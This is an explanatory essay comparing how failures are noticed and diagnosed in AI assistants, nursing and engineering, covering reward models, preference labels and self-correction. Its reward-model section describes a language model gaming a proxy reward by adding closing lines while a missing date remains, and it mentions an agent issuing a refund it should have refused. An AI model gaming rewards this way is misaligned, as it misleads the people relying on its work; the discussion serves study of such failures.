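# Noticing that an interaction went wrong and explaining what went wrong

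## What noticing and explaining a failure each involve

Noticing that something has gone wrong and explaining why are separate abilities. Nurses call for help with patients whose illness they cannot yet name, and people who use AI systems reject answers without giving a reason. Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten an email and responds to the draft with "that's not it". The draft may have dropped a meeting date, had the wrong tone, or still been too long, or the assistant may have edited the wrong one of two emails the user pasted. All four causes fit the reply equally well, and each needs a different fix.

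The reply is enough for detection, or noticing, which means judging that something has gone wrong without identifying where or why. Localization means pointing to the place where the failure first occurred. If the draft dropped the date, that place is the sentence the assistant cut. If the assistant picked up the wrong email, the failure occurred before it shortened anything, so searching the draft sentence by sentence will not find it. Causal diagnosis, or explaining, means naming the factor that would have prevented the failure if it had been different. Correction means changing the output to remove the failure.

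These steps can happen in a different order, and some may not happen at all. The assistant might correct a draft without diagnosing the problem, by writing a new one that happens to restore the date. It might know that the draft is too long but be unable to cut it without losing something the user wants. A user can also point to the closing line as the part that bothers them without knowing what is wrong with it.

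Researchers who study AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools) make much the same divisions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) splits the analysis of a failed run into whether the agent failed, why, and when failure became inevitable. A wrong decision at step 7 may not show until a later step fails its tests. Even detection can be hard, because an agent can continue to a wrong result without reporting an error, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it breaks. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in AI reasoning, describes localization (finding where the error is) as the link between recognizing a failure and revising the right part of the work.

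### What makes an explanation causal

A factor can accompany a failure without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm well, but moving it by hand doesn't change the weather. The entry surveys theories on which a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. By that standard, the needle's movement doesn't explain the storm, even though it helps detect it.

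The same standard rules out explanations that are true but irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant to show that an explanation must describe how the outcome would have differed if the factor had been different. The pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, the rejected draft may well use British spelling, but that doesn't explain the rejection if the user would also have rejected the draft in American spelling.

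A change made to test such a claim has to affect the outcome only through the suspected factor. A patient may recover after taking an ineffective drug because of the placebo effect. Similarly, the assistant may guess that length was the problem, write a shorter draft and be thanked, when the user was pleased because the rewrite happened to restore the date.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a definition for teams of AI agents that take turns on a task. An agent's mistake in a failed run is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps adjust so that they are correct too. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. This rule is a convention, but a sensible one for deciding what to repair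 first.

Three experts used the definition to label 184 failures. They read the logs and, where necessary, visited the websites an agent had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They already knew that every run had failed, but finding out where and why took them about 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure. On their first pass, each expert was unsure of between 15 and 30 percent of their own labels.

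Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, replays an agent's run with one step changed, lets the same agent continue from there, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah notes that the step that carries out a harmful action, such as issuing a refund the agent should have refused, is usually not the step that decided on it. Some failures also have no single source. In an artificial test case where two steps interacted to produce the outcome, Shah's method assigned them almost equal responsibility (0.44 and 0.45) and a third step almost none.

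Joint causes are also a problem for the simple test. If the email draft is too long and lacks the date, the user might reject it for either fault alone. In that case, fixing only one would not have prevented the failure, so a correct diagnosis has to name both.

### Noticing and interpreting in nursing

Nursing researchers distinguish the two abilities. Tanner (2006), in *Thinking Like a Nurse*, drew on a review of nearly 200 studies to propose a four-part model of clinical judgment: noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. A nurse notices signs that a patient may be developing a problem, interprets them, which includes explaining them, acts, and afterwards thinks about what went well or badly. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, applied the model to patients who are getting worse. They put monitoring vital signs under noticing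 and knowing the causes of deterioration under interpreting. Lasater, in *Clinical Judgment Development*, wrote a similar scoring sheet for student nurses. Students show noticing by recognizing departures from the expected pattern, and interpreting partly by telling rival explanations apart.

Interpreting a problem doesn't always produce a firm diagnosis, though. Tanner's *Facilitating Development of Clinical Judgment*, a handout for nursing instructors, describes a nurse thinking aloud about a symptom that two problems could produce. The nurse makes the checks that might distinguish them and still can't tell which it is. So the nurse tries something that could help with the first problem and would do no harm if the guess is wrong, then returns in ten minutes to see whether it is working. An assistant that responds to "that's not it" with a new draft is in much the same position. This approach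 is reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm and the result shows quickly.

*Uncovering the tacit*, a 2025 study of obstetric nurses, found that noticing, interpreting and responding often happen at the same time. One nurse described a patient who mentioned only slight dizziness and had normal blood pressure. With an earlier case in mind, the nurse still had her lie down, gave her fluids and checked her glucose. These activities can nevertheless be distinguished. In *Clinical judgement processes of midwives engaged in in-hospital midwife-led births*, Yamamoto, Okatsu and Kataoka (2025) observed nine Japanese midwives and asked them to think aloud. They identified picking up small changes in a woman's condition and looking for the root cause of a problem as separate categories of judgment.

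### The detecting and responding arms of a hospital

Hospitals make a related division in their rapid response systems, which let staff on an ordinary ward summon a team to the bedside of a patient who is getting worse. The system's afferent arm detects the deterioration, and its efferent arm responds. Clinical deterioration here means a move to a worse state that raises the patient's risk of organ failure or death. Lyons, Edelson and Churpek (2018) report in *Rapid Response Systems* that 3 to 9 percent of hospital patients deteriorate in this way.

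The detecting arm of a rapid response system works largely without identifying causes. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, lists typical grounds for calling the team: a heart rate over 140 or under 40 beats a minute, more than 28 or fewer than 8 breaths a minute, a sudden change in mental state, or a staff member's significant concern. None of these identifies an illness; a racing heart, for example, is consistent with bleeding, infection and several other conditions. Early warning scores combine such measurements. In Britain's National Early Warning Score, each vital sign adds points according to how far it is from normal, and the total determines what staff should do next. Lyons and colleagues note that newer scores, which draw on many variables in the electronic record, estimate a patient's risk but come with no treatment recommendation.

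Much of the explaining therefore falls to the responding team. Its members have to judge whether the patient has a reversible problem or is in the last stage of a terminal illness, often without having met the patient before. They don't always wait for a full explanation before starting treatment, and frequently give antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based on an informed guess about the organism. Tanner describes interpretation as part of one nurse's judgment, while a rapid response system lets one person notice a problem and another explain it. The system can even include what Roland, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Paediatric early warning systems*, call "watcher" patients, whom a nurse expects to get worse without being able to explain exactly why.

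### Preference labels, reward models, critiques and self-correction

AI developers also collect very large numbers of verdicts without reasons, in the form of preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same request a person preferred. If the user with the email had seen two drafts and picked the second, the label would record that choice but nothing about the missing date. In one respect, a label is less informative than "that's not it", because it doesn't show whether either draft failed. The person may have been choosing between two good drafts or two bad ones.

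A reward model is a model that learns from many such labels to predict preferences. It gives each response a single number, r. Developers usually connect the numbers to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common way of modeling pairwise comparisons. In it, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

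P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Developers then use the score to train a second model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then have the language model write new responses for the reward model to rate. An optimization algorithm makes highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less so. No person has to read these new responses. Each rating covers a whole response, so a draft without the date may get a low rating, but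 the rating doesn't show what is missing.

Developers have good reason to work this way, because people often cannot put their preferences into words. According to Lambert, the field began with the question of whether basic preference signals could be enough to solve hard problems. Lambert also calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective. Like a barometer's needle, a proxy can be moved without changing what it is meant to track. Suppose that in the labeled pairs, drafts that keep the date also tend to end with a polite closing line. A reward model that gives points for the closing line will predict people's choices quite well. But if the language model learns to add closing lines to drafts that lack the date, its reward will rise even though the date is still missing.

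A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an output. It can come from a person, the model that wrote the output, or an outside source such as another model or a search engine. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) sorts feedback in roughly this way. A critique doesn't always diagnose the failure. "This could be clearer," for example, adds little to the user's original complaint, while "The meeting date is missing" may be a diagnosis.

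Self-correction is a model's revision of its own answer, with or without outside information that the answer is wrong. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a common form in which the model answers, a model writes feedback on the answer, and the model revises it. Some versions skip the feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model gets no external or human feedback. Kamoi and colleagues write that the simplest versions rest on the hope that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them. This hypothesis may be true, but it is only about noticing errors, and a model that has noticed one still has to find the right change.

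Self-correction repairs one answer, while training on a reward model's scores changes how a model answers from then on. The two may need different amounts of explanation. A model might learn that dates matter from a thousand unexplained verdicts on a thousand emails, but it couldn't learn this from a single "that's not it." We therefore need to find out how far, in practice, the ability to notice failures differs from the ability to explain them, and whether predicting which reply people prefer, without diagnosing what went wrong, is enough for reliable self-correction and for reward models that can safely be used to train other models.

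### Where patients and conversations differ

Hospitals have studied their version of the problem for decades, so they are a useful but imperfect comparison. A patient's infection exists whether or not a nurse suspects it, and a laboratory can often confirm it later, whereas a bad reply is bad partly because someone judges it so. The email example contains both kinds of fault. Anyone can compare the draft with the original and see that the date is missing, or that it is the wrong email. Whether the tone is wrong depends on how this user wants to sound, so the user's considered judgment is the final test.

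A model that predicts the user's verdict therefore comes close to predicting the fault itself when the fault is one of tone, but when a date is missing, it predicts only whether the user will notice. Even in matters of taste, a user's choice between two drafts is not the same as the good the chosen draft does. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that preferences, rewards and costs are different kinds of thing, although reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a model of preferences as if it were the reward.

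Developers have another advantage over doctors in explaining failures. With a complete record of a conversation, they can go back to the turn before the failure, change one thing and run it again, as many times as the model's randomness requires. The user's reaction is harder to replay, since somebody still has to judge each new response. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a patient's decline can stop the drug, but can't return the patient to their condition before the first dose.

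## What can be worked out from a bare signal of failure

Detection is a smaller task than diagnosis in the sense that it only requires deciding whether something is wrong with a draft, not which of the possible faults it has. Someone who knows that a missing date ruined the draft also knows that the draft failed, but knowing only that it failed isn't enough to work out that the date was missing.

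Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the email was rejected because it dropped a date, had the wrong tone, was too long, or was the wrong email. If these four causes are equally likely, separating them takes 2 bits. The assistant could first ask whether the problem is the content. If it is, the assistant could ask whether it shortened the right email, and if not, whether the draft is too long. "That's not it" answers none of these questions. Evidence favors a cause only if that cause produces it more often than the others do, and here all four produce the same complaint.

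Real complaints can be slightly more informative. Suppose users let an overlong draft pass half the time but always object to the other three faults. A complaint then makes length half as likely as each of the other causes, which leaves about 1.95 bits of uncertainty instead of 2. Background knowledge can help much more. If 70 percent of an assistant's rejected drafts are too long and the other causes share the rest equally, only about 1.36 bits remain. The assistant can be right 70 percent of the time by always guessing "too long", but that accuracy comes from its record of past failures rather than from the latest complaint.

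### Fault detection and isolation in engineering

Control engineers, who design the systems that regulate machines such as aircraft and rocket engines, routinely separate the two tasks. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, calls fault detection "simply a binary decision" on whether any fault is present. Fault isolation means deciding this for each possible fault, which Varga calls "significantly more difficult". It combines localization with part of diagnosis, since it involves picking a fault from a list engineers drew up beforehand.

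Both tasks rely on residuals, which are typically differences between a machine's measured behavior and the behavior that a model of the healthy machine predicts. A residual should stay near zero until a fault occurs. For detection, one residual and a threshold may be enough. For isolation, engineers use several residuals that respond to different faults, and compare the pattern of alarms with each fault's known pattern, or signature. *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) gives a small example with four faults and three symptoms, F0, F1 and F2:

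| Fault | Symptoms it produces |
|---|---|
| Fault 0 | F0 only |
| Fault 1 | F1 and F2 |
| Fault 2 | F1 and F2 |
| Fault 3 | F2 only |

All four faults are detectable because each produces at least one symptom. But faults 1 and 2 have the same signature, so an engineer who sees F1 and F2 can't tell which fault has occurred. The email complaint is like a single symptom that all four faults produce. To give four faults different signatures, engineers need at least three yes-or-no symptoms, because two symptoms allow only four patterns and one of those has to mean "no fault". The complaint can serve as one of the three, and the other two correspond to the assistant's two questions.

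Fault 3 is recognizable only because the F1 alarm is absent. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) uses a stricter definition of isolability, under which one fault is isolable from another only if some residual responds to the first and not the second, so fault 1 is isolable from fault 3 but not the other way around. The stricter definition makes sense if alarms sometimes fail, because fault 1 with a missed F1 alarm looks exactly like fault 3.

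Simultaneous faults are harder to diagnose. If faults 1 and 3 occur together, the symptoms are the same as for fault 1 alone. Varga notes that engineers often lack the measurements to isolate any combination of faults, so they assume that faults occur one at a time. An assistant that looks for a single cause makes the same assumption, and would go wrong on a draft that is both too long and missing the date.

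Sometimes the sensors have collected enough information to isolate a fault (determine which one occurred), but the analysis discards it. *Neural Networks and Fault Probability Evaluation for Diagnosis Issues* compares methods on an industrial benchmark. Simple thresholds detected 84 percent of the candidate faults but isolated only 63 percent. A method that calculated the probability of each fault from the same residuals, the differences between measured and expected values, detected and isolated all of them, although a few of the results were too uncertain to rely on.

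Engineers can also design a system so that its faults can be told apart. Murata, Marzat and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Based on Structural Analysis*, studied a simulated cluster of rocket engines, where limits on weight and space restrict the number of sensors. They considered ten faults in one engine, with eight measurements available. They derived more than 16,000 candidate residuals from a model of the engine, then searched for the smallest sets that gave every fault its own signature. This required a list of possible faults and equations for their effects, which an assistant doesn't have for the reasons a user might dislike an email.

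### How much easier better feedback makes the search

Someone without a diagnosis can still try again, but whether that is practical depends on how many possibilities there are. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyze a learner that must find a hidden solution with L steps, choosing each step from k options. They calculate how the difficulty of learning grows under different kinds of feedback. The last column applies their formulas to five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

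| Feedback after each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | k^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | k × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the reduction in search comes from locating the first wrong step. Knowing its position lets the learner keep everything before it and search for one step at a time, though it doesn't explain the error.

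Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from a bare reward, as long as the feedback distinguishes everything the reward would and the learner can interpret it. The feedback may be noisy but not systematically misleading, so the proof doesn't cover a critic that regularly blames the wrong step.

The figure of 100,000 applies to a learner with no idea which steps are plausible, but a capable model starts with a good idea of which ones are. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will get all five right in 59 percent of attempts, so a bare "wrong, try again" works well. With fifty steps, it would need about 194 complete attempts on average, compared with about seven if it learned where each attempt first went wrong and restarted from there. These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last, but a model that has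 misread the question may make the same mistake every time.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) point out in *Feedback Descent* that a preference label conveys at most one bit per pair and doesn't explain why one output is better or how to improve it. They propose collecting a written reason with each comparison, because a reason can suggest what to change next, while a comparison only shows whether the last change helped. Their mathematical argument that written reasons lead to faster progress depends on idealized assumptions, and they present it as motivation, not as a guarantee.

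Each label carries at most one bit, but developers collect many labels. A thousand labels could in principle carry up to 1,000 bits, far more than the 2 bits needed to distinguish four causes. Whether the labels contain the information needed to distinguish those causes depends on which pairs people compared.

### What preference labels leave open

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and a one-point lead makes it about 73 percent. Suppose the reward has two ingredients, accuracy and length, with weights a and b:

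r = a × accuracy + b × length.

Suppose that in every labeled pair, the response that is one point more accurate is also one point longer. The difference in reward is then a + b, so the labels can be used to work out only the sum of the weights, not each weight. The table shows four sets of weights that fit such labels equally well. Its last column gives their predictions for a new kind of pair, in which A is one point more accurate than B but one point shorter.

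| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on length (b) | Chance of preferring the accurate, longer response | Chance of preferring the accurate, shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

More labels of the old kind would pin down the 73 percent more precisely without favoring any row. A test on fresh pairs of the old kind wouldn't expose a wrong choice either, because all four reward models would have the same outcome accuracy (how often they pick the preferred response). The difference would appear once a language model trained on the reward learned to write longer answers that were no more accurate. Researchers have found that real reward models confuse correlated features in this way.

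Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, so enough labels could separate the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much a partial correlation matters. They labeled pairs of responses with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained reward models on data in which the two were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs similar to the training data barely fell, from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. The correlation in their full source dataset was 0.63.

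The labelers can cause a similar confusion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also tend to prefer technical answers. If people rate answers only to their own questions, a reward model may wrongly attribute the preference for technical answers to the specialized questions instead of the experts.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the ambiguity of rewards more generally. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it down to a group of candidates. They worked out exactly which rewards remain candidates for several kinds of data.

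One of their results is that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfectly consistent ones. If everybody prefers A to B, we learn the order but not the size of the gap in reward. If 73 percent prefer A, and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the gap is about one point. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose people rank A above B and B above C. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 make B better than an even gamble between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 give the same ranking but make the gamble better.

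Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of all possible sequences of behavior, including short fragments, determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. This is consistent with the example of accuracy and length, because the result assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair, while the example excludes the pairs that would separate the two features.

Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. Adding five points to every response's reward doesn't change how the responses rank, so there is no need to find out whether the extra points belong there. More generally, according to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A developer who only wants to rank two drafts from the usual source may therefore not need to know why people prefer one of them.

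A change in circumstances can make the same ambiguity harmful. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for these outcomes average 5, as do rewards of 5 and 5, so an expert who maximizes average reward would behave identically under both. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 90 percent, the averages become 9 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data determine only such averages, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the probabilities have changed. Their theorem is about data such as expert demonstrations, but training on a reward model carries a similar risk, because the language model may start to write responses unlike those that people labeled.

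### Recovering a cause from many labels

The best objection to this argument is that developers can choose which pairs of responses people compare. If two responses are equally long and one is a point more accurate, the difference in reward is a. If they are equally accurate and one is a point longer, the difference is b. Suppose people prefer the more accurate response 73 percent of the time when length is equal, and have no preference between longer and shorter responses when accuracy is equal. Then a is 1 and b is 0, which rules out the other rows of the table. A hundred labels for each kind of pair would usually be enough to distinguish 73 percent from 50 percent, since chance typically moves the percentage by about 5 percentage points.

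Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe randomized, controlled comparisons as the gold standard and argue that developers should deliberately vary features of responses instead of collecting whatever comparisons come up. This produces a causal explanation without requiring labelers to give reasons: making responses more accurate raises the chance that people choose them, and making them longer doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity about the reward if each source rules out rewards that the other cannot.

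Besides the bare labels, this requires somebody to suspect that length matters and then write pairs that differ only in length. Such pairs are hard to write because shortening an answer often removes facts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that nobody can list every feature that might influence people, and that discovering features from data is significantly harder than measuring the effects of known ones. Features may also interact, so that people welcome extra length in a story but not in a summary.

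The explanation is also about people in general. A developer might learn from ten thousand labels that missing dates are a common reason for rejecting emails. This gives the assistant a better first guess when a user writes "that's not it", but that user may have disliked the tone instead.

### When a diagnosis is worth having

An assistant facing that user can redraft blindly or try to repair a specific fault. Suppose a blind redraft succeeds half the time. A targeted repair succeeds 90 percent of the time if the diagnosis is right and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong. If the diagnosis is right with probability q, the targeted repair succeeds with probability

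0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

A targeted repair is more likely to succeed than a blind redraft, which works 50 percent of the time, only if the diagnosis is right more than half the time. If the assistant guesses among four equally likely causes, its diagnosis has a 25 percent chance of being right and the repair succeeds 30 percent of the time. One well-chosen yes-or-no question raises the chance of a right diagnosis to 50 percent, which makes the repair as likely to succeed as a blind redraft. A second question identifies the cause and raises the success rate to 90 percent. An assistant that knows from experience that 70 percent of rejected drafts are too long could assume that cause without asking anything, and its repair would succeed 66 percent of the time.

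The better a model is at redrafting blind, the more accurate a diagnosis has to be before it helps. If blind redrafts worked 30 percent of the time, a diagnosis would need to be right more than 25 percent of the time. If they worked 80 percent of the time, it would need to be right more than 87.5 percent of the time.

Redrafting without a diagnosis can work better than a diagnosed repair when the assistant gets several attempts. If every redraft has an independent 50 percent chance of success and the user checks each one, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 94 percent, which is higher than for a single repair with a perfect diagnosis. But a 50 percent success rate could also mean that redrafting always restores missing dates and cuts excess length, and never fixes the tone or finds the right email. In that case, if the first redraft fails, the second will too. The first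 failure still helps with diagnosis if the assistant knows what redrafting fixes, because it rules out two of the four causes and so supplies one of the two missing bits.

### The net gain from self-correction

So far, the user has made it clear that the draft failed. A model that checks its own answers without such help will miss some errors and also raise false alarms, and revising a right answer can make it wrong. The change in accuracy is the share of answers it repairs minus the share it breaks:

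Gain = (share wrong × chance flagged × chance fixed) − (share right × chance wrongly flagged × chance broken).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It flags 60 percent of its 200 errors, which is 120 answers, and fixes 40 percent of those, which is 48. It also flags 10 percent of its right answers, which is 80, and makes half of those wrong when it revises them, which is 40. The net gain is eight right answers, or 0.8 percentage points. The table shows how easily this result changes.

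| Right answers wrongly flagged | Flagged errors fixed | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 48 | 40 | +0.8 points |
| 15% | 40% | 48 | 60 | −1.2 points |
| 15% | 80% | 96 | 60 | +3.6 points |

Better repairs can make up for worse detection. With a 15 percent false-flag rate, only half of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model fixes 40 percent of the wrong answers it revises and breaks half of the right ones, revision helps only when more than about 56 percent of flagged answers are wrong, so it isn't justified here. If the model fixes 80 percent and still breaks half of the right ones, the threshold drops to about 38 percent, and revision is justified.

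A diagnosis could help by raising the fix rate. In the email figures, a blind redraft fixes half of the flagged errors, which gives a net gain of zero at a 15 percent false-flag rate. For targeted repairs to fix 80 percent of the flagged errors, the diagnoses would have to be right 87.5 percent of the time. A diagnosis could also reduce false alarms, if a model that looks for a specific fault and finds none leaves its answer alone.

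Perfect detection would be valuable too. If the model flagged all 200 errors and nothing else, a fix rate of 40 percent would raise its accuracy by 8 points, but 120 wrong answers would remain. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave five models perfect detection by telling them whether their answers were right, which raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points more than unaided reflection. The fix rate depends on more than one ability, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes measuring detection, localization and correction separately.

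Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a more compact version of the formula. If p is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that become right, and γ the share of right answers that become wrong, then

Gain = (1 − p)c − pγ.

This is exact arithmetic, so it holds for any second pass. A revision helps only if c is more than p/(1 − p) times γ. That multiplier is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75 percent and 19 at 95 percent, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. The reviser that gained 0.8 points in the example has a c of 24 percent and a γ of 5 percent. It would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 95 percent by more than 3.5 points.

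Reitich illustrates how a change in accuracy can combine corrected answers with newly wrong ones. When the language model Llama 3.2 saw another model's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 of its own wrong answers but abandoned 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When the other model, Mistral, saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and abandoned 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. If researchers report only accuracy before and after, readers often can't work out how many answers were corrected and how many were lost. In one published test, GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after revising, and it could have fixed anywhere from none to all of its nine original errors.

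An answer's score may change from wrong to right without any better reasoning. A scoring program may mark an answer wrong only because it can't extract it from the text, then count a revision that states the same answer more clearly as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates changes in an answer's content from changes in its format.

Repeating the process doesn't necessarily produce a large gain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to many rounds, assuming that a question's chances of correction and corruption stay the same in every round. If they were also the same for every question, accuracy would settle at c/(c + γ), whatever its starting level. For the reviser in the example, this is about 83 percent, so repeated revision would slowly raise a model's accuracy from 80 percent but steadily lower it from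 95 percent.

A model doesn't have to revise every answer it flags as possibly wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studies rules that decide from the first answer alone whether to attempt a revision. Such a rule has to predict whether revising will help, which is different from predicting whether the answer is wrong, because a model may correctly flag an answer and still be unable to improve it. Zhang also adds two penalties to the formula, one for breaking a right answer and one for the extra computation. In the example with a gain of 0.8 points, the model repairs 48 answers and breaks 40. If breaking a right answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the model should keep its first answers, even without the penalty for computation.

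## Observational studies of hospital staff and patient records

The value of acting on an alarm depends on how often the alarm is right and how often someone then finds the cause. Hospital researchers have measured both by asking nurses how worried they are about each patient and by reviewing the records of patients who got worse. They observed ordinary care without changing it, so their studies can show how often staff notice a problem without explaining it, but seldom whether a better explanation would have saved a patient.

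### What worries nurses

In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of nurses on general adult wards. They collected 170 descriptions of what had worried the nurses, merged the synonyms into 37 signs, and sorted these into ten groups. Most groups contain signs another person could check, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, confusion, restlessness, new pain or a stalled recovery. But one group, "knowing without a rationale", contains only gut feelings and the sense that something is wrong.

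In 11 of the 13 studies that drew on nurses' own accounts, nurses described knowing something was wrong without being able to say why. This came up in none of the five studies that analyzed records of emergency calls. The reasons recorded for those calls were concrete, such as breathlessness, chest pain or drowsiness. Perhaps nurses with only a gut feeling rarely called, or perhaps they called and someone recorded a more acceptable reason. Either way, call records probably understate how often nurses notice a problem they can't explain.

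In seven of the 18 studies, nurses were worried before the patient's vital signs got worse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the research looked back at patients who had already deteriorated. A nurse is more likely to remember a hunch about a patient who collapsed than one about a patient who went home well. Douw and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results and call for studies that record worry as it happens.

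### Why worry is hard to put into words

Skilled people can struggle to explain what is wrong, partly because they often don't know which cues they are responding to. The cues can also be small and depend on what is normal for one patient. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22 articles and concluded that worry rests on knowing the patient. Its example is a usually boisterous patient who becomes somber. A doctor who has never met this patient would see only a quiet person in bed with normal vital signs.

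A nurse who can't justify a worry may not report it. Byrne and colleagues describe nurses who feared being wrong or expected doctors to dismiss their assessment, and who waited until the patient was clearly worse. Douw and colleagues point out that in systems that add worry to a score based on vital signs, a nurse may be unable to call for help until the vital signs deteriorate too. Explaining a worry better wouldn't remove every obstacle. Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses didn't call the rapid response team even though they were concerned and knew the patient met the criteria. These studies don't measure how many patients were harmed because a nurse hesitated.

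Douw and colleagues hope their list of signs will help nurses express their concerns. A nurse who reports that a patient is clammy, restless and quieter than yesterday gives the doctor something to check, even if neither of them knows the cause yet.

Nurses may also check a patient more often when they are worried, so how often they record observations can reflect concern that nobody has put into words. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used intensive care records from US hospitals to predict 12 hours ahead which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. A standard score based on vital signs identified 24 percent of these patients, and 12 percent of its alarms were right. A model that also counted how often nurses had recorded observations identified 28 percent, and 26 percent of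 its alarms were right.

Some of that improvement may have come from fitting the new model to the data, since the standard score used fixed points and a fixed threshold. Frequent charting may reflect a doctor's orders as well as a nurse's concern. Still, the counts helped with prediction even though they contain no explanation of what is wrong. In a hospital trial, other researchers had already tested a warning system built partly on nurses' record-keeping.

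### How accurate worry is

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) recorded nurses' worry about patients as it happened. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic gave each patient a score from 0 to 4, called the Worry Factor, at the start of a shift and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 expressed increasing worry. The scores covered 31,159 patient-shifts, during which there were 169 serious events: 86 rapid response calls, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitations.

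The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, meaning they gave a score of 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked a clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers who didn't know the scores then examined each case, and a majority confirmed 380 (77 percent). Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others.

The scores also predicted which patients would go to intensive care within 24 hours, with an ROC area of 0.92 when the researchers grouped the scores into three levels and 0.96 when they used all five. An area of 0.92 means that, given one patient who was about to be transferred and one who wasn't, the nurse's score would rank the first as higher risk about 92 percent of the time, counting each tie as half. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that this is better than most published early warning scores, although those were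 tested on different patients at other hospitals.

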